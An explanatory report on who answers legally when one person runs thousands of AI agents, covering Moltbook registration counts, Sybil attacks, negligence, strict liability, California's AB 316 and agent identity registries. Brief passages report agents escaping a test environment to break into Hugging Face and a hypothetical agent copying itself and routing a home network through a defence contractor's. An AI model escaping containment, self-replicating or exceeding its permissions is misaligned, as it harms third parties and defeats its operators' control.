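# Accountability when one person operates thousands of AI agents

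## What it means for one person to run thousands of agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Agents post on forums, buy goods, write code and send messages. The person who deploys and directs an agent is its operator, and all of one operator's agents form a fleet, whether or not outsiders can see that they belong together. Lawmakers and websites wrote most of their rules for a single person, whom a court can find, a manager can watch and a creditor can sue. When one person runs thousands of agents and some of them do harm, it is no longer obvious who should be held responsible or how to enforce that responsibility.

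A provider and a platform also influence what an agent does. The provider supplies the AI model or the agent software, and the platform is the service on which the agent acts, such as a social network, a shop or a code host. One such platform is Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that opened in late January 2026 to AI agents only. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that operators install on their own computers. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a scheduler in OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default and runs it through a checklist. One item has the agent fetch a fresh instruction file from Moltbook's server and follow it. The operator writes other files, which set the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Because of these files, *When Agents Talk* (2026) likens a Moltbook agent to a "programmable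 persona", though some operators probably leave their agents a good deal of latitude.

The provider, the operator and the platform all shape each post. The provider supplies the model, the operator writes the files, and the platform edits the checklist. The platform's changes can have a noticeable effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues observed that agents' behaviour shifted at once when Moltbook changed a hard constraint, such as a rate limit, but that agents ignored softer advice until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist.

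An operator may not even know how many agents they are running. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.5, a model that can divide a complex task among as many as 100 sub-agents and direct them itself. A single instruction may therefore start a hundred agents that the person who gave it did not set up.

### What a fleet costs

Published bills for working agents are few and mostly second-hand. *Dva AI agenti stáli firmu 257 dolarů měsíčně* (2026), on the Czech site Jarvis AI, reports that the American company SaaStr paid $257 a month for two agents, one in marketing and one in customer care, and that the tools around the AI cost more than the AI itself. For coding agents that run without limits, *Agentic AI Cost, Platforms, and Operational Discipline* (Trent, 2026) cites a range of $5 to $8 per software task, with costs for the same task varying as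 much as thirtyfold. At SaaStr's rate, 5,000 agents would cost about $640,000 a month. That is surely too high for most fleets, since an operator can share the tools among all the agents, and an agent that sends short messages needs far less computing than one that writes software. Whether one person can afford thousands of agents therefore depends on the kind of work they do.

Steve Ancheta, the founder of the software company Zig.ai, works with hundreds of agents, according to an interview by Koetsier (2026), *He runs 100s of AI agents … here's how*. Ancheta's business is an AI platform, so this is a vendor's account. Larger numbers come from public blockchains, where owners can register agents and anyone can see which digital wallet holds each one. The 10,000 agents in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) belonged to 394 wallets. The largest wallet held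 779 agents, and ten wallets together held 51.4%. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found a similar concentration in a bigger sample, with the top 1% of Ethereum wallets owning 58.5% of the agents. Much of this concentration comes from bulk registration, as 446 transactions, 2.6% of the total, created almost half of the agents. On another blockchain, Base, one address had received 6,975 agents, but it registers agents and distributes them, so it is not clearly one person's fleet.

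The owner of a wallet with 779 registered agents may run all of them or none. These records make it credible that one person runs hundreds of agents. They also show that thousands are easy to register, but not that thousands are working for one person.

### The Sybil attack

Where a system counts participants, as in a vote, a sign-up bonus or a set of independent reviews, an operator does not need working agents, because extra names are enough. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many independent participants to gain influence or rewards meant for many. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research on peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store or process data for one another with no central manager. Such networks guard against a bad machine by giving the same job to several machines, but this fails if one machine is using several names.

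Douceur asked whether a computer can tell, without help from a trusted authority, that two strangers on the network are distinct participants. He made assumptions that favor the defender: every message from an honest participant arrives within a bounded time, and nobody can break the cryptography. Under these assumptions, a computer can learn about a stranger only by testing it directly or by trusting reports from others it has already accepted.

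A direct test sets a task that one machine could not do under two names at once, such as a hard puzzle with a time limit. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can present ρ identities. That limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If the tests come one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine to pass under any number of names.

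Vouching is no better at keeping out invented identities. If a newcomer needs q participants to vouch for it, a group of q attackers, or a smaller group with the computing power to pass for q, can vouch for as many invented names as it likes. If the honest participants do not coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can pass the tests of q of them under one name, then those of another q under a second name, and so on. With 10,000 honest participants and q set at 100, the attacker gets 100 accepted identities.

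Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless three conditions all hold: all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of bad participants in the system. Douceur argued that in a large network, nobody can justify assuming these conditions or bring them about in practice.

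Despite its reputation, Douceur's result does not show that an authority solves the problem. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method by which an authority could ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity. In practice, that takes a manual or in-person check, which is costly at scale. A system can also depend on an authority that nobody thinks of as one. For example, a system that tells machines apart by their internet addresses relies on whoever hands out the addresses.

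Cheap agents make the first condition, equal resources, even harder to meet. An ordinary user spends a minute of attention on a sign-up test, while an operator needs only a little computing to pass it and can buy more. This is why there is interest in two ways of supplying the missing authority: registries that tie each agent to a person, and personhood credentials, which prove that the holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which one.

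### The Moltbook count

Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, ran the site from one database rather than as a peer-to-peer network, so he could have acted as the authority Douceur describes. Instead, anyone could register an agent with a single request to the server, without logging in. A human could then claim the agent by email and a post on X, but *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes that link as optional. Five days after Schlicht began work on the site, Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* puts their combined posts at a little over 124,000.

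On 31 January, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, told Moltbook that anyone could access its database using a key found in the site's public code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained about 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners. The resulting ratio of 88 agents per owner was widely repeated, but Moltbook did not limit the rate of registration or check that an "agent" was an AI rather than a person with a script.

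Some of those agents were a Wiz researcher's own, and Wiz does not subtract them from the total. Gal Nagli had tested the site by having an agent register accounts in bulk, but reports differ on how many. In a post of 31 January that NDTV reproduced, Nagli put the number at 500,000. Three days later, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Nagli "could register a million agents in minutes", which describes what Nagli could do rather than how many agents were registered. By 6 February, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported Nagli as saying that the agent had registered 1 million. Most likely, half a million accounts existed on 31 January, and Nagli either added more or rounded up later.

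Removing 500,000 test accounts leaves a million agents and lowers the average to 59. Removing a million test accounts lowers it to 29. The average of 88 is correct only if Wiz's total included none of the test accounts, which seems unlikely given the date of Nagli's post.

None of the three averages shows how many agents a typical owner had, because most registered agents probably had no recorded owner. Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the 'Reddit for AI'* supports this reading. It reported that in March Moltbook claimed 2.8 million agents, of which human creators had verified just under 200,000, or 7%. Dividing all the agents by the recorded owners assigns the ownerless ones equally to people who may never have had more than one. The ratio of 88 is therefore too weak to support the heavy centralization that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*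 inferred from it.

The count of owners is also unreliable, because one person can have several X handles. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that 31% of 18,651 owner accounts had no followers, which suggests that people created many of them just for Moltbook. An operator with 50 agents and 50 throwaway handles would appear in the records as 50 owners with one agent each. Li also found groups of agents with serial names, the largest with 167 members.

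The number of agents is also a poor measure of their activity. Only about 185,000 agents, some 12% of those registered, posted or commented during the period that *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's initial sample, nearly all of them on one day, while Nagli's hundreds of thousands of accounts were idle. Li attributes the four accounts to a single controller because, when two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. But Li also found that their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which could mean several operators or one with a good stock of templates.

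### A fleet of 5,000

From here on, this report uses a hypothetical operator with $100,000 that a court could take. The operator runs 5,000 agents that each take 200 actions a day, for a total of one million daily actions. One action in 100,000 harms somebody, for example through a false accusation in a post, a payment to the wrong account, or a deleted file. That comes to about ten harmful actions a day, or 3,650 a year.

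Each agent does harm about once in 500 days, so a platform that judges accounts one at a time will find a clean record for nearly all of them. Together, though, the agents are close to certain to do harm on any given day. If their errors are independent, the chance of a day without harm is about 1 in 22,000. The errors may well not be independent, since agents that share a model and a set of instructions can make the same mistake. In that case, the same yearly total of harms could occur in a single afternoon.

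The case has three versions. In the declared fleet, the operator tells every platform which agents are theirs and keeps records of what each one does. In the careless fleet, the operator hides nothing but doesn't keep track of the agents, which run under whatever accounts were handy and whose logs nobody reads. In the disguised fleet, 5,000 agents pose as 5,000 separate people, which is a Sybil attack. Counting only the ten harmful acts understates the harm in this last version, because 5,000 false votes or reviews can do damage even when each one looks harmless.

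Holding such an operator to account takes four things, and having one of them does not bring the others.

Arbel and colleagues call the link from each agent's actions to the human who answers for them "thin identity", and consider it the necessary first step whenever a human should be liable. The operator of a declared fleet discloses this link. For a careless fleet, the link exists in a record such as a payment or hosting account, but an investigator has to find it. A disguised operator has made an effort to break it.

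Someone also has to show that the agents share an owner. If one person runs 5,000 agents, a victim who traces a harmful act by one of them to that person still doesn't know which other agents they run, and a platform that bans that one agent leaves the other 4,999 running. Conversely, Li could argue from timing alone that four Moltbook accounts had one controller, without learning who it was.

Nobody can read a million actions a day, so the operator has to supervise the fleet through clear instructions, limits on what an agent may do, automatic checks, and a way to stop all 5,000 agents at once. An operator's openness doesn't show how well they supervise. The declared operator may be inattentive, and the disguised one may watch the fleet very closely because the disguise depends on it.

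Someone also has to pay for the harm. Divided among a year's harmful acts, $100,000 is about $27 each. The declared operator is easy to find and quick to admit ownership, but runs out of money at least as soon as the other two.

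## The view that the operator should answer under ordinary law

The simplest view is that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does, and that deploying 5,000 increases the liability without changing the rule. Ayres and Balkin (2024) make the legal case for this view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They regard AI programs as technology that some people use and that affects other people, and ask which people should be responsible for that use and under what conditions. Because AI agents lack human intentions, they would judge an agent's behaviour by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people who deploy it to those standards.

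Exempting operators from ordinary law would reward them for replacing people with software. A shop pays when its clerk carelessly misinforms a customer. If it paid nothing when software did the same, it would have a reason to replace the clerk, even with software that made more mistakes. The number of agents doesn't excuse the operator either. A company with 5,000 employees is liable for their carelessness at work, although no manager can watch them all.

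A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to a grandmother's funeral, that passengers could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to request it before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees, because a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether or not a chatbot supplies it. The case was easy, though, because the chatbot was on the airline's own site and there was no question about whose it was.

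Much older law also relies on a known human. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, and that each worked through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. Rajagopalan adds that some AI agents have no identifiable human behind them, a problem no liability rule can solve alone.

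### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove that the operator owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) identifies two main ways an operator can breach the duty, by choosing an agent unsuitable for the task or by failing to supervise it diligently. Ayres and Balkin add careless instructions, such as a prompt likely to produce defamatory text, and careless publication of the result.

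The operator may not owe the victim a duty of care. Herbosch finds no general duty that applies to everyone who deploys an AI agent. People owe a general duty when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Otherwise the duty depends on their relationship with the victim, as between doctor and patient, and courts sometimes limit recovery for purely economic loss. The harms in the hypothetical fleet are false accusations, misdirected payments and deleted files, none of them physical. Defamation law covers the accusations, and a customer of the operator may have a contract to rely on, but a stranger who only loses money may have no claim. This gap predates AI, but a fleet that works online will often cause losses of this kind.

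Where a duty exists, American courts often decide whether an operator breached it with the Learned Hand test, named after the judge in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the average harmful act costs its victim $200, and an automatic check costing $50,000 a year would stop 40% of such acts. A single agent commits 0.73 harmful acts a year, so checking it would save about $58, and its operator would not be negligent for leaving the check out. The fleet commits 3,650 harmful acts a year, so the same check would prevent 1,460 of them and save $292,000, and leaving it out would clearly be negligent. The check becomes worth its price at about 860 agents.

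The court should compare the cost of the check with the loss across the whole fleet, even if the operator asks it to consider only the agent that did the harm. This is because the operator decides once, for every agent, whether to install the check.

Fleet size does not affect whether the operator must take a precaution whose cost rises with every action. Each action carries an expected loss of $200 divided by 100,000, or a fifth of a cent. A person cannot review an action for that price, whether the operator runs one agent or 5,000, so the Hand test never requires anyone to review every action. Herbosch likewise accepts that an operator may sometimes check only notable results, or review performance in general, when closer supervision would cost more than it saved. A large fleet therefore raises the standard for shared safeguards, such as filters, spending limits and a common off switch,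 but not for reviewing individual actions.

Causation is harder to prove. The claimant must show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and Herbosch notes that even a well-designed agent sometimes errs. If the missing check would have stopped 40% of harmful acts, each of the 3,650 victims can show only a 40% chance that it would have prevented their harm. On those odds alone they all lose, even though the operator's negligence harmed 1,460 of them. If the check would have stopped 60%, they would all win, and the operator would pay for 3,650 harms despite causing only 2,190.

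Herbosch proposes borrowing from medical malpractice law, where some courts compensate a patient for a lost chance of recovery. Each victim would then receive 40% of their loss, and the operator would pay for roughly the harm that the negligence caused. Another option is to shift the burden of proof to the defendant, as the European Union once proposed. With software, an expert may also be able to test causation more directly, by running the missing check on a record of the harmful action to see whether the check would have stopped it. That depends on logs, and Herbosch suggests treating logging as part of the operator's duty.

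### Can a fleet's harm be unforeseeable?

An operator is negligent only if the harm was foreseeable, and AI agents behave in unexpected ways. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that courts may struggle to determine foreseeability and blame when autonomous systems cause harm.

Herbosch replies that the claimant need only show that the category of harm was foreseeable, not the precise event. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says the same, citing authorities from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. One of them is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and an explosion burned him. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them, and the boy won. *Foreseeing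 the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injuries caused by AI agents, applies similar reasoning to a developer who argues that the chain of events was novel or obscure.

The defence that harm was unforeseeable is even weaker for a fleet. If one agent has a 0.2% chance of doing harm on a given day, its operator can fairly be surprised when it does, but the chance of harm over a year is 52%. The fleet is expected to commit ten harmful acts a day. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − e^−10, or about 99.995%, and the yearly total will nearly always fall between 3,500 and 3,800. An operator who can predict the number of victims that closely cannot say that the harm was unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted who the victims would be.

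If the agents' errors are linked, the daily figure no longer holds. The defence still fails, because an operator who gives 5,000 agents the same model and instructions can foresee that they may all go wrong together.

Foreseeability alone does not prove negligence. A large trucking company can also forecast its accidents, but courts do not find it negligent merely for running trucks. The claimant still has to identify a reasonable precaution that the operator failed to take.

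The defence could still succeed where the kind of harm is new. Herbosch's reply assumes agents that do specific tasks and fail in ways that are easy to imagine. Herbosch concedes that more autonomous systems might behave in entirely unforeseeable ways, and agents have since become much more general. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who accepts an agent's offer to speed up a slow internet connection and later learns from the FBI that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The householder could hardly have expected that kind of harm. Blycha and colleagues answer that published incidents have put deployers on notice that agents exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions. That argument is persuasive for an operator who follows the field, but less so for a householder.

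The operator of a fleet also gains experience quickly. Five thousand agents complete 500 agent-days of work in 2.4 hours, so a type of error that a single agent makes once in 500 days will probably turn up on the first day. The operator may fairly call that kind of harm unforeseeable when it first occurs, but not a week later.

### California's AB 316

A bolder defence is that the AI caused the harm on its own. California has barred this defence since 1 January 2026 through Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". An operator plainly uses AI, and the section makes no exception for large numbers of agents.

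Under the section, defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, raise any other affirmative defence, and point to the comparative fault of others. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims, according to the Senate committee's analysis. An operator can therefore argue that this kind of harm was unforeseeable, that no reasonable check would have prevented it, or that the provider was partly to blame.

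The California Legislature's final bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), reports the technology trade group TechNet's objection that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The enacted text does not support this objection, since amendments kept those arguments available.

AB 316 also did not overturn any line of cases. The final analysis calls the bill "largely preemptive" and the defence legally untested, and the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports that the rule was in force in December 2026 and mentions no court that has applied it. The bill is best understood as a precaution against courts wrongly accepting the defence in the future. Its sponsors wanted that precaution because litigation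 is slow. The University of San Diego (2025), which houses one of the sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute, wrote a letter supporting the bill that compares AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot blame the dog.

Blycha and colleagues report that California itself also sued a provider, OpenAI, on 16 November 2026. The suit alleges that the company endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A claimant suing an operator for negligence would also have to show a known danger and a missing precaution, but the California suit has not yet established anything about operators.

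### Vicarious liability

Under vicarious liability, a person pays for a wrong that someone else committed on their behalf, even if the person paying was not at fault. This rule makes employers pay for harm caused by careless employees. Its advantage for a fleet of agents is that the claimant would not have to show what check the operator should have installed.

The rule, however, requires an agent in the legal sense. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American agency law that courts often rely on, an agent must be an individual, an organisation, a government body or another entity that can hold rights and duties. Software is none of these, so Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law only as an analogy. Under the Restatement, a principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, is liable for a wrong that falls within the agent's actual authority or that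 the principal later ratifies. If courts extended this rule to AI, a claimant would have to prove that the agent was acting for the operator and within its authority, and that its conduct would have been wrongful if a human had done the same. The operator would then have to pay for each of the year's 3,650 harmful acts that met those conditions, however good the supervision.

Authority is harder to prove when instructions are vague. Kolt discusses a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, without making clear which tactics are authorised. Drawing on the philosopher Matthew Oliver, Kolt warns that simply applying agency law to AI would create a perverse incentive. Principals are less likely to be liable for agents they control less, so operators could avoid liability by failing to control their agents. The operator of the declared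 fleet, who gives precise instructions and keeps good records, would be liable more often than the careless operator. Ayres and Balkin's approach avoids this problem because liability depends on whether the operator used the agents reasonably, and leaving 5,000 of them without clear limits is unreasonable.

Kolt draws on a second rule in the Restatement, which makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. This is a form of direct negligence, and it covers careless operators whom the first rule might miss.

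Sub-agents complicate the analogy further. A human agent may normally appoint a sub-agent only if the principal has indicated consent or an emergency requires it, and is then responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. An AI agent that starts a hundred sub-agents cannot bear that responsibility, so unless the operator does, nobody on the operator's side will. An operator who deploys a model able to create sub-agents seems to have consented to them, but Kolt doubts that agency law can fully settle such questions.

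Court decisions so far give only indirect help. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a claim proceed that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. Blycha and colleagues describe the alleged agent as the vendor, a legal person, not its software.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the claimant would have to prove even less. They would need to show that the operator's agent caused the harm, but not that the operator was careless, that the agent had authority to act, or that a missing check would have prevented the harm.

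Strict liability would also affect how many agents people run. Suppose the operator installs the $50,000 check and takes every other precaution that the Hand test requires. The fleet still commits 2,190 harmful acts a year, which cost their victims $438,000, or about $88 per agent. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss. If each agent earned its operator $50 a year after expenses, the operator would profit from a fleet that does more harm than good, and could double the fleet on the same terms. Under strict liability, an operator able to pay would run an agent only if it earned more than the harm it did. This is an advantage over negligence when an operator is deciding between 500 agents and 5,000.

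Herbosch finds, however, that people who deploy AI agents are generally liable only for negligence today. He thinks strict liability would be too inflexible, since some agents are too complex for a user to make a fully informed choice. The better an operator understands the risks, the closer Herbosch would bring the standard to strict liability. An operator with 5,000 agents and months of error records is about as well informed as anyone could be. Herbosch also worries about discouraging uses of AI that benefit other people, and suggests insurance schemes or subsidies to spread the cost.

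Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability for whoever deploys a swarm of agents as "a live legal question". They argue that strict liability would become an obstacle to using agents at all without infrastructure that lets operators manage and insure the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports that lawyers, technologists and former officials at a closed workshop were more enthusiastic. They valued assigning responsibility in advance, for instance through strict liability, because each party could then price its own risk. But they had in mind dividing responsibility among builders, platforms and users, rather than putting it all on the operator.

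Liability rules do not act on the agents themselves. Kolt points out that AI agents do not respond to pay and penalties as employees do, and that they often fail because they lack competence. Arbel and colleagues consider human liability necessary but insufficient, because agents make countless decisions that no human reviews. This objection applies most strongly to the hope that liability will prevent particular errors. Liability can still lead an operator to choose a better model, give it fewer permissions or run fewer copies.

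### Contracts made by electronic agents

Contract law needs less adjustment than any other part of ordinary law. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract between them even if no individual was aware of it or reviewed the terms. A seller who sues the operator must prove the agreement and that the agent was acting for that operator, but whether the operator was careless does not matter. On Ayres and Balkin's account, the operator also cannot object that they did not know what the agent was doing.

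With a fleet, one bad instruction can create thousands of debts. If the operator wants a single $40 item but the instruction reaches every agent, the fleet may place 5,000 orders worth $200,000, twice what the operator owns. The operator's best answer is another ordinary rule, that courts interpret a party's intention as a reasonable person would have understood it. A reasonable seller who receives 5,000 identical orders from one declared operator would suspect a mistake. Orders from a disguised fleet look like they come from 5,000 separate customers, so the seller has no reason to suspect a mistake and has a much better claim to be paid. Contract law therefore gives the operator a modest reason to declare the fleet.

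It does little for bystanders. The person whom an agent falsely accuses in a post has no contract with anyone.

### Penalties per violation

Few people will sue over $200, so a fleet can do a great deal of harm by causing many small losses. Statutes that fix a sum for each violation make such cases worth bringing, because the claimant or regulator does not have to prove the size of the loss.

Suppose a statute imposes a $500 penalty for each harmful act. The fleet's operator would owe $5,000 a day for ten violations, or $1.825 million a year. That comes to $365 per agent, the same as for someone running a single agent. Such penalties grow in proportion to the fleet, whereas a flat fine of $10,000 would cost the operator of 5,000 agents only $2 per agent. But this operator owns $100,000, which would run out after 200 violations, on about the twentieth day, and further violations would then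 cost the operator nothing.

When a statute sets a penalty per violation, the total depends on what it counts as a violation. American copyright law, as Ayres and Balkin note, allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. The number of agents or copies doesn't raise that limit. The maximum is therefore $150,000 if all 5,000 agents reproduce the same photograph, but $750 million if each reproduces a different one. The operator's instructions may be nearly identical in both cases, so a penalty per violation can be a poor measure of how badly the operator behaved.

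### The objection from intent

The $150,000 maximum applies only to wilful infringement, which raises a wider objection to relying on existing law. Fraud, most serious crimes and some civil claims also require a guilty state of mind. A public figure suing for defamation in the United States, for example, must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If an agent writes and posts the statement while its operator is asleep, the agent has no human intention and the operator has never seen the words. Ayres and Balkin themselves warn that rules based on intention might shield the use of AI from liability.

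The objection has little force in the case of the disguised fleet. Nobody creates 5,000 false people by accident, and the operator's instructions show the intention whatever the size of the fleet. Markovic reports a warning by Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre that prosecutors might have to search millions or billions of reasoning logs for the intent of an AI-run company. That is a real difficulty when software runs the company, but an operator's instructions are likely to be far shorter.

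Most of the difficulty concerns operators who run their agents carelessly. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Where a rule requires knowledge or purpose, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. They note that tort law already treats a person as intending a consequence if the person acts knowing that it is substantially certain.

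This principle does not apply to a fleet merely because the chance of harm on any day is 99.995%. A national trucking company is just as certain to injure someone this year, and courts treat those injuries as accidents. Knowing that someone will be harmed is different from knowing that a particular act will harm a particular person. The operator cannot claim to be surprised by the harm, but expecting it does not turn carelessness into intent.

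Ayres and Balkin's other argument is about free speech. Courts sometimes require proof of a guilty mind so that fear of a mistaken verdict does not silence people. The US Supreme Court required it in prosecutions for threats partly for this reason in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Ayres and Balkin argue that an AI program does not need this protection because it has no political liberty and feels no such fear. This argument works well for civil claims. It is less convincing for crimes, because the human operator is the one who would go to prison and can be frightened into silence.

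Their proposal would also change the law rather than apply it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest a narrower change, in which courts would weigh a set of factors to decide when AI conduct should count as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. Legislatures can change the law more openly. A bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023 would have removed the intent requirement for certain securities violations involving AI and made the person responsible strictly liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

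Until such changes come, a careless operator has a fair defence to a charge of fraud, but the defence weakens as complaints arrive. Before the first complaint, a prosecutor can show little more than negligence. A fleet that commits ten harmful acts a day will soon draw complaints, and an operator who reads them and leaves the fleet running knows what the fleet is doing.

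## The view that every agent should be registered to a person

A negligence claim, a contract claim and a penalty per violation all need a defendant. Victims who cannot find out whose agent harmed them have nobody to sue. Nor can they send the operator complaints, which would make any further harm knowing rather than merely careless. On this view, liability has no effect until somebody can trace the act to a person, so each agent should be linked to a person before any harm occurs.

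In the hypothetical fleet, how much the operator pays depends on how many victims can trace the agent that harmed them. The fleet's 3,650 harmful acts a year, at $200 each, cost victims $730,000. Suppose the operator is strictly liable and the fleet earns $50 per agent, or $250,000 a year. If only one victim in 20 can trace the agent and sue, the operator pays $36,500 and keeps the rest, so a rule that ought to close the fleet leaves it very profitable. If four victims in five can, the operator owes $584,000 under the same rule, more than twice what the fleet earns.

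In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had to wait to learn who was responsible for an attack by about 700 agents. It announced on 16 July that a swarm of agents had broken into its systems. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, OpenAI reported five days later that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that future attacks may be harder to attribute, because a malicious operator can hide their involvement and an agent with no human principal might run on computers that nobody monitors closely.

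### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which links an agent's actions to a responsible human, from thick identity, which separates AIs into lasting actors, each with its own coherent goals. Thin identity resembles the rules that require banks to identify the customer behind a transaction.

Their story of the householder whose network ended up using a defence contractor's network shows the difference between thick and thin identity. The householder's agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents built on other companies' models. One agent in the chain, which gives its name as a particular build of Claude, approves the route that causes the trouble, and nobody claims that agent afterwards. Thick identity concerns whether the copies are one actor or many. A claimant needs to know who sent the unclaimed agent, which is a question of thin identity.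 The name the agent gave doesn't help answer it, since any software can present any name.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that holding humans liable is enough on its own. They want the law to also put incentives on the agents directly, for example by taking resources the agents need for their goals. Such a penalty deters nothing if it falls on the wrong AI, so they propose the algorithmic corporation, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run.

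When one person runs the whole fleet, though, thin identity, which links each agent to a person, provides most of what a court needs. The operator chooses the model, instructions and safeguards for all 5,000 agents, and a court can judge those choices without deciding where one agent ends and the next begins.

The idea of an ID for this purpose goes back at least to *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), in which Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Others could use the ID to find information they need before dealing with the system or after an incident. Arbel and colleagues say the proposal could solve the problem of thin identity but not thick identity.

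### How an identifier works

Most designs rely on public-key cryptography, in which an agent holds two linked keys. It signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use the public key to forge one. Registration then works as follows:

1. The operator proves their identity to a registry, which records it.
2. The registry issues the agent a credential, a signed statement that the agent's public key belongs to someone on its books. The credential carries an identifier and need not show the operator's name.
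3. The agent signs each request it sends, such as a post or an order.
4. The platform checks the signature, confirms that the registry has not revoked the credential, and stores the identifier with the request.
5. If the action harms someone, the victim takes the stored identifier to a court or another authority, which can require the registry to name the operator.

The signature proves that someone with the private key sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the operator wanted the action, or even that the sender is an AI. A thief who copies the key can act in the operator's name, and the registry will then lead the victim to the wrong person.

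Internet standards bodies have agreed mainly on the signing step. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published *HTTP Message Signatures* in 2024. It defines how software signs a web request and how the recipient checks the signature, but each application has to settle how the recipient finds the right key and learns whose it is. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, to work on these two questions for bots and agents. In the group's early drafts, a signed request points to a web address where the sender publishes its keys.

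A signed request identifies whoever controls the address where the signing keys are published, which is often the agent's provider. When OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, a website could confirm that a visitor came from OpenAI, but not which customer had sent it. The provider would have to look up the customer and agree to disclose the name. An operator who runs an open model on their own machines has no such provider, and can publish keys at an address that reveals very little.

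### Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers

If an agent showed the same identifier everywhere, the shops, banks and forums it visited could combine their records and learn a great deal about its owner. A proposal from August 2026 tries to avoid this. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and the Center for AI Safety brought together 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators, who produced the design that Hadfield and colleagues describe.

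The agent would register with a third party, which would tie it to a responsible person or company and give it a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. The identifier is different for each counterparty, so a shop and a bank that dealt with the same agent could not match their records without the registry's help. Hadfield and colleagues compare it to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets someone with a good reason trace the owner.

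The registry could also hold a standard profile of each agent, listing the model and company behind it, the tests it had been through, the principal's identity, what the agent may do, and who approved that. A counterparty could ignore identity, check only that an identifier exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive parts and release them only if the agent had caused harm, and only under due process of law.

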